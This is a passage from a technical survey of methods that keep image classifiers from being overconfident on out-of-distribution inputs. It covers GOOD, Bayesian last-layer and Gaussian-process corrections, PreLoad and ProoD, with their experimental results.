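Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images from the tiny images, but other pictures of the same kinds of object remained. If an outlier is a photograph of a cat, the loss penalizes confident labels for all images within 0.01 of it. A network that cannot distinguish this cat from the cats in CIFAR-10 can reduce this penalty only by becoming less confident about those too.

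Their remedy is to demand certificates only for the easier outliers. In each training step, the quantile version of GOOD works as follows:

1. Compute the loss with radius ε for each of the 128 outliers in the batch.
2. Sort the outliers by this loss.
3. Keep that loss for a chosen share with the lowest values.
4. For the rest, compute the loss with a radius of zero, which penalizes confidence on the image itself but not around it.

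The share appears in the classifier's name. Training GOOD60, for example, targets certificates around 76 of the 128 outliers and handles the other 52 much as outlier exposure would. The target is all 128 for GOOD100 and none for GOOD0. Towards the end of training on CIFAR-10, the images exempted by the sorting included the pictures of CIFAR-10 classes that remained among the outliers. For the digit classifier, dark images tended to be the difficult ones.

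The table shows what different shares did to the CIFAR-10 classifiers, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD images and ε = 0.01.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 85.1% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| GOOD20 | 88.5% | 78.9% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% |
| GOOD60 | 90.2% | 71.7% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
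| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 64.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 49.6% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

With GOOD100, the average confidence on genuine test photographs fell below 50%, although 90.1% of the labels were correct. The AUC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary classifier. These drops are smaller with GOOD80, which Bitterwolf and colleagues consider arguably the best compromise for CIFAR-10. Its confidence on genuine photographs is still low, so the threshold of 0.5 in the meat inspectors' system would probably reject many correctly labelled photographs.

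### Strong certificates for house numbers, weak ones for photographs

The guarantees varied greatly between tasks. None of these classifiers had trained on the OOD test sets.

| Task and classifier | OOD images | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, GOOD100 (ε = 0.03) | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| | Classrooms | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD80 (ε = 0.01) | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
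| | House numbers | 94.0% | 41.4% | 38.0% |
| | Uniform noise | 95.8% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, GOOD100 (ε = 0.3) | Letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| | Clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |

The certificates are very strong on house numbers. The classifier is 96.3% accurate and has an average confidence of 91.5% on genuine house numbers, while the certified upper bound on its confidence averages 14.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The guaranteed AUC on those photographs is still 82.9% at twice the training radius. This is the easiest of the three tasks, though, because photographs of animals and vehicles look nothing like house numbers. Smooth noise, which looks more like the soft digits and backgrounds of house-number images, is harder. GOOD100's guaranteed AUC on it is 73.5%, and GOOD80's is only 3.9%.

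The CIFAR-10 classifier's guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100 is 42.3%, which is below chance. The certified bounds on its confidence average 64.4% for CIFAR-100 images, almost the same as its average confidence on CIFAR-10 images, so they hardly separate the two datasets. The looseness of IBP explains only a small part of the low AUC. The attack alone reduced the AUC to 48.2%, so even a perfect proof could not have certified more than that.

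Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that GOOD80's guaranteed AUC still exceeds outlier exposure's adversarial AUC of 11.0%. This makes GOOD80 provably better in the worst case, though an operator could rely on neither classifier under attack. ACET's adversarial AUC on the same images is much higher, at 74.5%. If its true worst-case AUC is close to that figure, ACET is far more robust than GOOD80 at this radius, and it is also better on unaltered images. At ε = 0.03, three times the training radius, ACET's adversarial AUC fell to 34.5%, slightly below GOOD80's 36.0%. GOOD80's guaranteed AUC at that radius was 32.6%.

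On the digit task, GOOD100 separated digits from letters with an AUC of 99.0%, although it had never trained on letters. Its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, compared with 75.0% on letters for ACET and 87.9% for outlier exposure. Its remaining confidence on letters was often reasonable. For example, it classified one "I" as a 1 with 95.9% confidence. But it was usually unsure about the letter "o", which people often cannot tell from a zero, and oddly confident about "y". Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that it uses different features than people do.

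Almost none of this success carries over to the certificates. A radius of 0.3 is large for a thin pen stroke, and the certified bounds on letters average 99.2%, so the guaranteed AUC is only 3.3%. The AUC under attack was 53.8%. The true worst case could be anywhere between these two AUCs, since the bounds may be loose or the attack may have missed confident images. In a system that reads handwritten forms, GOOD100 would detect ordinary letters well but offer practically no guarantee against altered ones.

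### How much accuracy GOOD costs

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as almost none. Compared with ordinary training of the same networks, this is largely right:

| Task | Ordinary training | GOOD0 | GOOD80 | GOOD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 95.5% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 89.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% |

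The exceptions are small. On digits, GOOD100 makes about twice as many errors as the ordinary classifier. On house numbers, it makes fewer errors than the ordinary classifier but more than GOOD0, which is trained the same way but without certificates, so the certificates seem to raise the error rate by 0.7 percentage points.

The result is also remarkable compared with certified robustness on familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% for an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 classifier at the slightly smaller radius of 2/255. In the later comparison by Mao and colleagues, the best methods reached about 80% at that radius.

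A likely reason is that GOOD needs tight bounds only around outliers, where there are no classes to tell apart. If IBP's upper limit for the weighted sum is zero or less for every unit in some hidden layer, those units' outputs must all be exactly 0, and the bounds for all later layers are exact, however many there are. A classifier can have constant output around noise or furniture and still tell cats from dogs elsewhere, but a certificate for a familiar image has to cover a region where the classifier must tell them apart.

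But this comparison leaves out some of the lost accuracy, because its ordinary classifiers use the same architecture as GOOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose networks that suit IBP, with seven layers of weights for digits, eight for the other two tasks, and no normalization layers. Practitioners who don't need certificates would choose a different architecture. Meinke and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and reached 95.0% accuracy. GOOD80 makes roughly twice as many errors as that network, 9.9% compared with 5.0%, even though certified training adds no errors to the shallower architecture.

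Meinke and colleagues, the same three researchers who developed GOOD, are much harsher about it in their later paper. They describe its accuracy as far from the state of the art and report that its network, though shallow, uses more memory than a 50-layer ResNet. When they retrained GOOD80 on CIFAR-10 with different outliers, its accuracy was 87.4%. On CIFAR-100, the settings that had worked for CIFAR-10 gave less than 25% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Better settings might have helped, but a larger number of classes is difficult for GOOD because its training is unstable and 100 classes already involve 10,000 logit differences. The same paper removed the limit on the classifier's architecture by moving the certification to a separate detector.

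### Attacks that start on flat ground

Flat regions can make certificates easy to obtain, but they also leave most attacks without a gradient to follow. Where all units in a layer are off, small changes to the image don't affect the output, so the gradient is exactly zero.

Suppose a two-class network has one input x, and its logit difference is 10 × max(0, x − 0.7). An outlier at x = 0.5 can move by up to 0.3, so it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The confidence is exactly 50% up to x = 0.7 and rises to 73.1% at 0.8, where the logit difference is 1. An attack that starts at 0.5 has no slope to follow, so its result is 50%. Five random starting points would all land on the flat part below 0.7 about 40% of the time. IBP computes an upper bound of 73.1% in one calculation, and in this case the bound is exact.

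Ordinary robustness tests suffer less from this problem, because an accurate classifier's predictions are unlikely to be flat in a whole ball around a familiar image. The training aims for flat predictions around OOD images, however. On digits, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most OOD images lay in regions where the predictions of their GOOD classifiers were completely flat. The usual random starting points made the problem worse, since a random change of up to 0.3 often moved an image into such a region.

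On digits, they adapted the attack to start within 0.01 of the original image instead of anywhere in the ball. Images with higher contrast were more likely to have a usable gradient, so a second attack first raised the contrast as far as the ball allowed, setting pixel values above 0.7 to 1 and lowering all others by up to 0.3. It then halved its step size whenever a step failed to raise the confidence. Meinke and colleagues later added an attack that needs no gradient and tries up to 5,000 changes.

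Attacks can also miss adversarial examples outside flat regions. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which 200 attack steps from each of ten random starting points failed to change the predicted label, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classified as a two.

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue for proofs mainly because even their adapted attacks may have missed confident images. For the retrained GOOD80 classifier on house numbers, Meinke and colleagues measured an adversarial AUC of 76.8% and a guaranteed AUC of 43.4%, so the true worst-case AUC lies somewhere between the two. They suspect that the gap is partly due to the attack, because the classifier predicts an essentially random class on an OOD image, which makes its confidence hard to maximize.

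## Removing overconfidence at infinity without density models, 2020 to 2024

A classifier trained with GOOD is still a ReLU network, so its confidence tends to 1 far from the data in almost every direction, regardless of what it certifies around photographs. CCU prevents this, but only by modelling the density of images. Other researchers corrected the behaviour at infinity without a density model, by changing how a network turns its last features into probabilities. Most of their methods work on an already trained network.

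### A Gaussian over the last layer's weights

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, although other values may fit the training data almost as well. Networks with those values can make different predictions far from the data. A Bayesian neural network therefore uses a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, and averages the class probabilities over it.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that for two classes, putting a Gaussian distribution on only the last layer's weights is enough to stop the confidence from tending to 1. These weights w have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the earlier layers stay as they are. The classifier needs only one logit, the difference between the two class scores. This logit is wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers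 compute.

Because w is Gaussian, the logit is Gaussian too, with mean μᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). No exact formula gives the average class probability over such a logit, but the probit approximation comes close. It replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, which has nearly the same shape. The probability of the first class is then about 1/(1 + exp(−z(x))), where

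z(x) = μᵀφ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x)).

Averaging over the weights thus has the same effect as shrinking the logit, and the shrinkage is stronger where the variance is larger.

Along a ray from the origin, the features eventually change linearly with distance, for the same reason the logits do in the ReLU theorem. The logit's mean and standard deviation then both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off, and so does the confidence.

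For example, the one-unit network's logit difference to the right of zero was 0.5 times the distance. Suppose the weight is now Gaussian, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Distance | Mean of the logit | Standard deviation | Confidence, fixed weight | Confidence, Gaussian weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% |
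| 200 | 100 | 100 | almost 100% | 83.1% |

At a great distance, each individual value of the weight gives near certainty for one class, the first if the weight is positive and the second if it is negative. About 84.1% of this Gaussian lies above zero, so the exact limit of the confidence is 84.1%, and the probit approximation gives 83.1%. Averaging lowers the confidence only to the extent that different weights predict different classes, as in an ensemble whose members each predict a class with near certainty. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, hardly any weights would be negative, and the limit would exceed 99.9%.

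### A bound that also covers familiar inputs

In general, the theorem bounds the limit of the confidence by 1/(1 + exp(−B)), where

B = ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)).

Here λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. The proof uses the fact that the mean μᵀφ(x) is at most ‖μ‖ times the length of φ(x), while the variance is at least λ_min(Σ) times the square of that length. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation therefore cancels the length in the bound.

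The theorem concerns the limit, but the same inequalities hold at every input, because dropping the 1 under the root in z(x) can only increase z(x). The bound therefore holds at any distance from the data, including on the training images, so it cannot separate them from noise. If the bound were 60%, for example, the classifier's confidence on a training image of a cat could not exceed 60% either.

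Kristiadi and colleagues also proved a version with a Gaussian over the weights of all layers, using a linear approximation of how the network's output depends on its weights. Neither proof requires the Gaussian to be a true posterior. When they tried a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction on toy data, the confidence again levelled off below 1, but its pattern near the training points no longer followed the data.

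In their main experiments they used the Laplace approximation, which takes the trained weights as the mean and derives the covariance from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, that weight gets little variance. The covariance is

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, I is the identity matrix, and σ₀² is the variance of the weights before any training. Raising σ₀² lowers the confidence at every input, including familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it by a compromise between assigning high probability to the correct classes of held-out familiar images and being unsure about uniform noise. The method thus does use OOD examples, though only to set one number.

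This step needs no retraining. For two classes, z(x) has the same sign as the trained network's logit, so under the probit approximation the predicted labels and accuracy don't change.

### Scaled noise, photographs and attacks

For the two-class experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes in each dataset that a classifier most often confused. They tested confidence far from the training data on uniform noise images multiplied by 100. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence on this noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost the 50% minimum for two classes. Mean confidence on familiar test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

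They then tried the method on all the classes of each dataset, which the theorem does not cover, and multiplied the noise by 2,000.

| Training data | Mean confidence on familiar images: ordinary / last-layer Laplace | Mean confidence on scaled noise: ordinary / last-layer Laplace | AUC on scaled noise: ordinary / last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% / 98.4% | 100.0% / 99.9% | 0.1% / 9.6% |
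| SVHN | 98.5% / 93.2% | 98.7% / 27.5% | 11.9% / 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% / 92.8% | 98.7% / 17.4% | 10.9% / 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% / 74.6% | 99.5% / 5.9% | 2.8% / 99.9% |

The method worked on three of the datasets but failed on the digits. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the variances of that posterior were too small, which would match the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a confidence limit below 1 can still be as high as 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all layers did much better on the digits, with a mean confidence of 55.6% on scaled noise, but did worse on scaled noise for the other datasets.

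On real images, the gains were slight. The CIFAR-10 classifier's AUC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% against images of house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% against images of classrooms.

The last-layer version adds little computation. For CIFAR-10, computing the covariance took 23 seconds, and classifying the test images took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer version that did well on digits took 151 seconds to classify the same images. With many classes, even the last layer's covariance matrix can be too large. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has about two million last-layer weights, and the full matrix would need a row and a column for each. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore approximate it by combining two small matrices, one for the features and one for the classes.

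The method offers almost no protection against attacks. Kristiadi and colleagues changed the pixels of uniform noise by up to 0.3 to maximize the ordinary network's confidence, then gave the result to the Bayesian version. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian version's mean confidence was 99.7% and its AUC was 9.1%. An attack aimed directly at the Bayesian version might be even more effective.

ACET has the opposite strengths. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ACET had a mean confidence of 78.1% on the attacked noise but 100.0% on the scaled noise. Adding the last-layer Gaussian lowered confidence on the scaled noise to 16.0% and left confidence on the attacked noise almost unchanged, at 76.8%. The two methods can therefore complement each other, but on digits the combination remained 100.0% confident on scaled noise.

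### Variance that grows faster than the logit

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, a second paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), attributes the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of features in a network and adds infinitely many more to correct it.

Each feature max(0, x − c) on a line switches on at its own point c and has a random weight. At an input x beyond c, it adds variance proportional to (x − c)². With finitely many features, all are on beyond some point, and from there the variance grows only as the square of the distance. If the switching points instead continue evenly without end, new features keep switching on. Adding up (x − c)² over all switching points between 0 and x gives x³/3, so the variance grows as the cube of the distance.

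With infinitely many features, the random function becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Kristiadi and colleagues use one copy of the construction for positive inputs and a mirrored one for negative inputs, and average over the N coordinates of the input. The resulting process has mean zero and variance

k(x, x) = (σ²/3N) Σᵢ |xᵢ|³,

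where σ² sets its scale. The variance is zero at the origin, so after one centres and scales the data to lie close to the origin, the process hardly affects predictions there. Each class's logit gets its own independent copy of the process.

The theorem assumes a ReLU network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights, the linear approximation in those weights, and a version of the probit approximation for C classes. Then for every nonzero input x and every class c,

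p(y = c | αx) → 1/C as α → ∞.

The approximation divides each logit's mean by √(1 + (π/8)v), where v is now at least k(αx, αx). The mean grows at most in proportion to α, while the square root grows at least in proportion to α^1.5, so all the adjusted logits shrink to zero and the softmax becomes uniform. Unlike the earlier theorem, this result covers any number of classes and shows that confidence approaches its lowest possible value.

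The approach to the limit can be slow, however. Suppose the Gaussian process adds a variance of 0.01 times the cube of the distance to the one-unit example:

| Distance | Confidence, Gaussian weight | Confidence, Gaussian process added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| 20 | 82.9% | 76.5% |
| 200 | 83.1% | 63.0% |
| 2,000 | 83.1% | 54.4% |

The adjusted logit shrinks only with the square root of the distance, so halving it requires going four times as far.

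For images, the bounded pixel values are a bigger obstacle. If every pixel value lies between −1 and 1, the added variance is at most σ²/3. With σ² = 1, this would lower a logit of 10 to no less than 9.4, which hardly changes the confidence. A much larger σ² would lower the confidence substantially, but the added variance depends only on the sizes of the pixel values. Photographs of a car and a cat with similar brightness and contrast get about the same variance, so any σ² large enough to make the classifier unsure about the car would also make it unsure about the cat.

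Kristiadi and colleagues therefore propose a variant that also applies the Gaussian process to the network's internal representation of the input, to improve uncertainty estimates closer to the training data. Rashid, Kristiadi and colleagues later describe performance on nearby out-of-distribution data as more of an afterthought in this kind of method.

The method needs no retraining, and the added variance takes little computation because it requires only a sum over the input's coordinates. The method leaves the mean of every logit unchanged, which preserves the predicted label when there are two classes. With more classes, the label can in principle change, because the approximation shrinks each logit according to its own variance. For example, two logits with means of 2 and 1.9 would swap order if the first had a much larger variance. Neither the theorem nor the formula gives a bound for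 an attacked image.

### An extra logit that outgrows the others

Adding a class for outliers does not fix a ReLU network, because the new logit is just another straight line and need not have the steepest slope. Rashid and colleagues found a simple way around this in their method PreLoad, short for "Producing Larger Logits away from Data". They feed the extra class the squares of the last layer's features. If g₁(x), …, g_d(x) are these features, the extra logit is

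Σᵢ vᵢ gᵢ(x)² + b,

where training may choose the vᵢ freely as long as they are positive. The ordinary logits remain weighted sums of the features themselves. If the features grow with distance, the squares eventually win.

PreLoad is trained on familiar images labeled with their classes and on outliers labeled with the extra class. The outliers came from Hendrycks and colleagues' cleaned set of 300,000 images. A user can train PreLoad from scratch or add it to an existing network. In the second case, Rashid and colleagues first train only the new weights for ten passes through the data, then fine-tune the whole network for another ten.

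Suppose the extra logit in the one-unit network is 0.01h² − 5. At a distance of 1, the first class has a probability of 62%, almost the same as before. Its probability rises to 99.998% at a distance of 25 and is still 99.3% at 50, but it falls to 27% at 60, because the extra logit exceeds the first class's logit beyond 58.5. At a distance of 200, the extra class has practically all the probability. The crossing point depends on the learned weights, and no theorem gives its location.

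For any network with finite last-layer weights, the method guarantees that no original class's probability tends to 1 as an input moves to infinity along a ray. For a ReLU network, it also guarantees that the extra class's probability tends to 1 in almost every direction.

The first part is weaker than it may look. The gap between class c's logit and the extra logit is a sum of terms w_ci gᵢ − vᵢgᵢ² plus a constant, where w_ci is class c's weight for feature i. Each term is at most w_ci²/(4vᵢ), so the gap has a fixed upper bound over all inputs. As with the last-layer Gaussian, that bound also applies to familiar images, so if a classifier assigns 99.9% confidence to a cat image, the resulting bound on confidence must be at least 99.9%. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalization already keeps a network's confidence from approaching 1, because the logits stay bounded. But a logit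 difference bounded by 10 still allows a confidence of 99.995%.

The second part assumes that the matrix describing the features in each affine region has no two identical rows. This assumption is mild for logits but not for the features of a ReLU layer, because any two features that are off throughout a region both have zero rows. The proof needs only the weaker condition that at least one feature keeps growing along the ray. Where all features are off, as on the left side of the one-unit network, the extra logit stays constant and the conclusion fails.

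PreLoad also does not make the original classes more evenly likely, so the extra output has to serve as the signal to reject an input. Dropping that output and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to one would give the ordinary softmax, which becomes certain far from the data.

### PreLoad on far-away and real images

Rashid and colleagues measured the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a classifier accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. They created far-away inputs by multiplying uniform noise by 10,000, or by moving noise a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. PreLoad accepted none of these inputs on any of the five datasets. The ordinary classifiers accepted almost all of them, and on CIFAR-10 a classifier trained with outlier exposure accepted all of them.

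Adding a plain "none of these" class was unreliable. Over five training runs, CIFAR-10 classifiers with this class accepted an average of 20% of the multiplied noise, with an error of 20 percentage points. These figures are consistent with one run accepting all of the noise and the other four accepting none. The result of each run presumably depended on the slope of the extra logit.

On real images and ordinary noise, squaring the features made little difference. The table gives the average share accepted over six OOD test sets.

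| Training data | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | "None" class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 70.6% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

PreLoad and the plain extra class performed about equally well, so the improvement over the ordinary classifier probably comes from training an extra class on real outliers. The theorem is about the squares, which matter mainly for inputs far outside the range of images. Another method, which fits a Gaussian mixture to the features, also rejected every far-away input, but it accepted 38.0% of the OOD images on CIFAR-10 and 66.0% on CIFAR-100.

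The averages hide PreLoad's weakness on near OOD images. The CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 80.5% of CIFAR-10 images with PreLoad and 79.2% after ordinary training. When Rashid and colleagues added PreLoad to an existing network, the share rose to 88.9%.

Training from scratch also reduced accuracy, and adding PreLoad afterwards avoided most of the loss:

| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | PreLoad from scratch | PreLoad added afterwards |
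|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| SVHN | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 71.9% | 76.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the version added afterwards kept 4.9 more points of accuracy but accepted an average of 39.5% of OOD images instead of 25.9%. PreLoad adds almost no computation at test time because it adds only one output to the last layer. Rashid and colleagues did not train it against attacks but suggest doing so in future work. The theorem gives no bound for a ball around an image.

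### Distance-aware networks and later work

Another approach keeps the features sensitive to distance. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits the weights of the earlier layers, which provably keeps distances between features related to distances between inputs. Suppose a block of layers turns x into x + g(x), and g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most α, with α below 1. By the triangle inequality, the block multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α.

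Keeping the Lipschitz constant of each residual branch at or below α < 1 prevents two different inputs from getting identical features, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and α = 0.9, the network can multiply the distance between two inputs by anything from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 613. The constraint also puts no upper bound on the classifier's confidence for a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

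Kristiadi and colleagues tested a related method, deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features but does not control distances in this way. On scaled noise, its CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 56.5%, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary network and 17.4% for the last-layer Gaussian. Deep kernel learning also requires retraining.

More recent papers have not closed the gap between guarantees in the limit and behavior on realistic inputs. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares uncertainty estimates for two-class problems. On its two main datasets, a Gaussian process classifier had high average uncertainty on OOD inputs, while fully connected ReLU networks had low or zero uncertainty however much training data they had. The paper suggests that the extreme probabilities may result from using ReLU networks, even with approximate Bayesian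 methods. This is consistent with the theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues, which allow the limiting confidence to be very close to 1 unless the added variance grows fast enough.

Density models have also returned, now estimated over a network's own features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, adopts a theorem about networks that use such a density as the amount of evidence for a prediction. The evidence tends to zero far from the data if the density has bounded derivatives and the matrix describing the features has linearly independent rows in every affine region. The second condition again rules out regions where a feature is constant.

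Hoffmann and Klein study a case where the limit matters in practice: forecasting Alzheimer's disease. They derive the class probabilities of a Bayesian model as the prediction time goes to infinity. On synthetic and real data, they find that the model already reaches this limiting behaviour a few years after a person's last known measurements, and a forecast can easily extend that far.

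## Separating the certified detector from the classifier, 2021 to 2022

GOOD bounds a classifier's confidence around a photograph, which none of these corrections at infinity does, but its single shallow network must both classify the images and keep its interval bounds tight. Meinke and colleagues divided these tasks between two networks in their Provable out-of-Distribution detector (ProoD), presented at NeurIPS 2022. A small network estimates whether an input is in-distribution, and interval bounds certify only that network. A separate, ordinary network classifies the input.

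### One bound for any classifier

ProoD uses the same mixture as CCU but replaces the density models with the small network, called the detector here. Let w(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is in-distribution, and s_y(x) the main network's softmax probability for class y. The output is

p(y|x) = w(x) s_y(x) + (1 − w(x))/K.

Now suppose an attacker can move an OOD image x anywhere in a ball, and interval bounds prove that the detector's estimate never exceeds w_max there. No softmax probability can exceed 1, so at every point x′ in the ball

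p(y|x′) ≤ w(x′) + (1 − w(x′))/K = ((K − 1)/K) w(x′) + 1/K ≤ ((K − 1)/K) w_max + 1/K.

With ten classes and a w_max of 0.1, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 throughout the ball.

This derivation uses only one fact about the main network, that its probabilities don't exceed 1, so the bound would hold even if the attacker could choose the softmax output freely. The main network can therefore have any depth and any kind of layer, including the normalization layers that GOOD had to avoid. The number of classes hardly matters either, because ProoD bounds a single number instead of every logit difference.

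The drawback of this generality is that the main network can't improve a certificate. If the detector's certified maximum is 0.9, the bound is 0.91, even if the main network assigns equal probability to every class throughout the ball.

On unaltered OOD images, either network can keep the mixture's confidence low if the other fails. Meinke and colleagues train the main network with outlier exposure, so it usually gives these images nearly uniform probabilities, and the mixture then stays nearly uniform whatever the detector's estimate. The detector matters mostly when an attack has fooled the main network.

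### Training the detector

The detector computes one logit g(x), and w(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))). Its training minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−g(xᵢ))) + (1/M) Σⱼ log(1 + exp(ḡ(zⱼ))),

where the xᵢ are N familiar images, the zⱼ are M outliers, and ḡ(zⱼ) is the interval upper bound on g over the ball around zⱼ. The first sum uses the familiar images as they are. Only the outliers get a ball, because ProoD does not aim for robustness on familiar inputs.

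The radius was 0.01, as for GOOD on CIFAR-10. The outliers for the CIFAR tasks came from OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs, because the creators of the tiny images had withdrawn them over offensive labels. The detector has five layers of weights and takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network. Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between a detector's size and its guarantees.

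Training was much more stable than with GOOD, although both methods slowly raise the radius and the weight of the outlier loss.

### What the bias shift trades away

The two sums have equal weight, so the detector learns as if half of all inputs were worst-case outliers. As a result, w(x) is often low even for familiar images. After training the detector, Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ, the bias shift, to its logit.

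Adding Δ multiplies the estimated odds that an input is in-distribution by exp(Δ). For a perfect detector, a shift of 3 would be the right correction if in-distribution inputs were about 20 times as common as OOD inputs instead of equally common.

The shift also weakens the certificates. A certified maximum of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 20.1 gives 2.23 to 1, or a probability of 0.69, which raises the confidence bound for ten classes from 0.19 to 0.72. The table compares this OOD image with two hypothetical photographs of cats.

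| Image | Detector before shift | Softmax confidence | Final confidence, no shift | Final confidence, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD image, certified worst case | at most 0.1 | at most 1 | at most 0.19 | at most 0.72 |
| Clear photograph of a cat | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Blurred photograph of a cat | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The shift makes the confidence on the clear cat useful. But the confidence on the blurred cat is now below the bound for the OOD image, so this pair no longer counts towards the guaranteed AUC.

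A larger shift gives the main network more influence on the ranking. This helps on unaltered images, where the main network is more accurate than the certified detector.

Δ has to be fixed before training because the usual training loss doesn't reward a certificate. If Δ were learned, it would keep increasing, since a larger Δ raises the confidence on familiar images. As Δ grows, w(x) approaches 1 everywhere and ProoD becomes an ordinary outlier-exposure classifier without guarantees. Meinke and colleagues trained a main network for each whole-number shift Δ from 0 to 6 and compared the networks on held-out outliers. They kept the one with the highest guaranteed AUC among those that beat outlier exposure on unaltered images, or the one with the highest ordinary AUC if none did. This gave shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for Restricted ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs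 of nine kinds of animal.

### Training the classifier around a fixed detector

Meinke and colleagues trained the main network by applying the outlier-exposure loss to the mixed probabilities p(y|x) instead of the softmax. This gave better guarantees than training the network separately and mixing in the detector afterwards. They call it semi-joint training because the gradient passes through the mixture but updates only the main network, so the detector and its certificates stay fixed.

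On Restricted ImageNet, semi-joint training raised the guaranteed AUC from 50.1% to 57.5% against photographs of flowers and from 57.9% to 65.7% against cars. Both versions use the same detector and shift, so their certified bounds on the OOD images are identical, and the improvement must come from higher confidence on the in-distribution animal images.

The separate version can still add some certification to a classifier already in use without retraining it. The classifier loses no accuracy because the mixture keeps the predicted class.

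### Behaviour at infinity

ProoD also prevents asymptotic overconfidence, through a constraint on the detector's last layer. Write the detector's logit as

g(x) = b − Σⱼ cⱼ hⱼ(x),

where the hⱼ(x) are the outputs of its last hidden units. Training may choose the cⱼ freely as long as all of them are positive, so every output weight −cⱼ is negative. Each active unit then counts as evidence that the input is OOD.

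The theorem concerns the points tx along a ray from the origin. By the convexity argument from 2018, the detector is affine beyond some point on the ray, so each hidden unit's output there is hⱼ(tx) = t uⱼ + dⱼ. If at least one slope uⱼ is not zero, every class probability p(y|tx) tends to 1/K as t grows.

The proof takes three steps:

1. A ReLU output is never negative. A line with a negative slope would eventually fall below zero, so no uⱼ is negative, and any slope that isn't zero is positive.
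2. All the cⱼ are positive, so the sum in g grows without limit, g(tx) tends to minus infinity, and w(tx) tends to 0.
3. By the confidence bound, no class probability can stay above 1/K in the limit. The probabilities sum to one, so each must tend to exactly 1/K.

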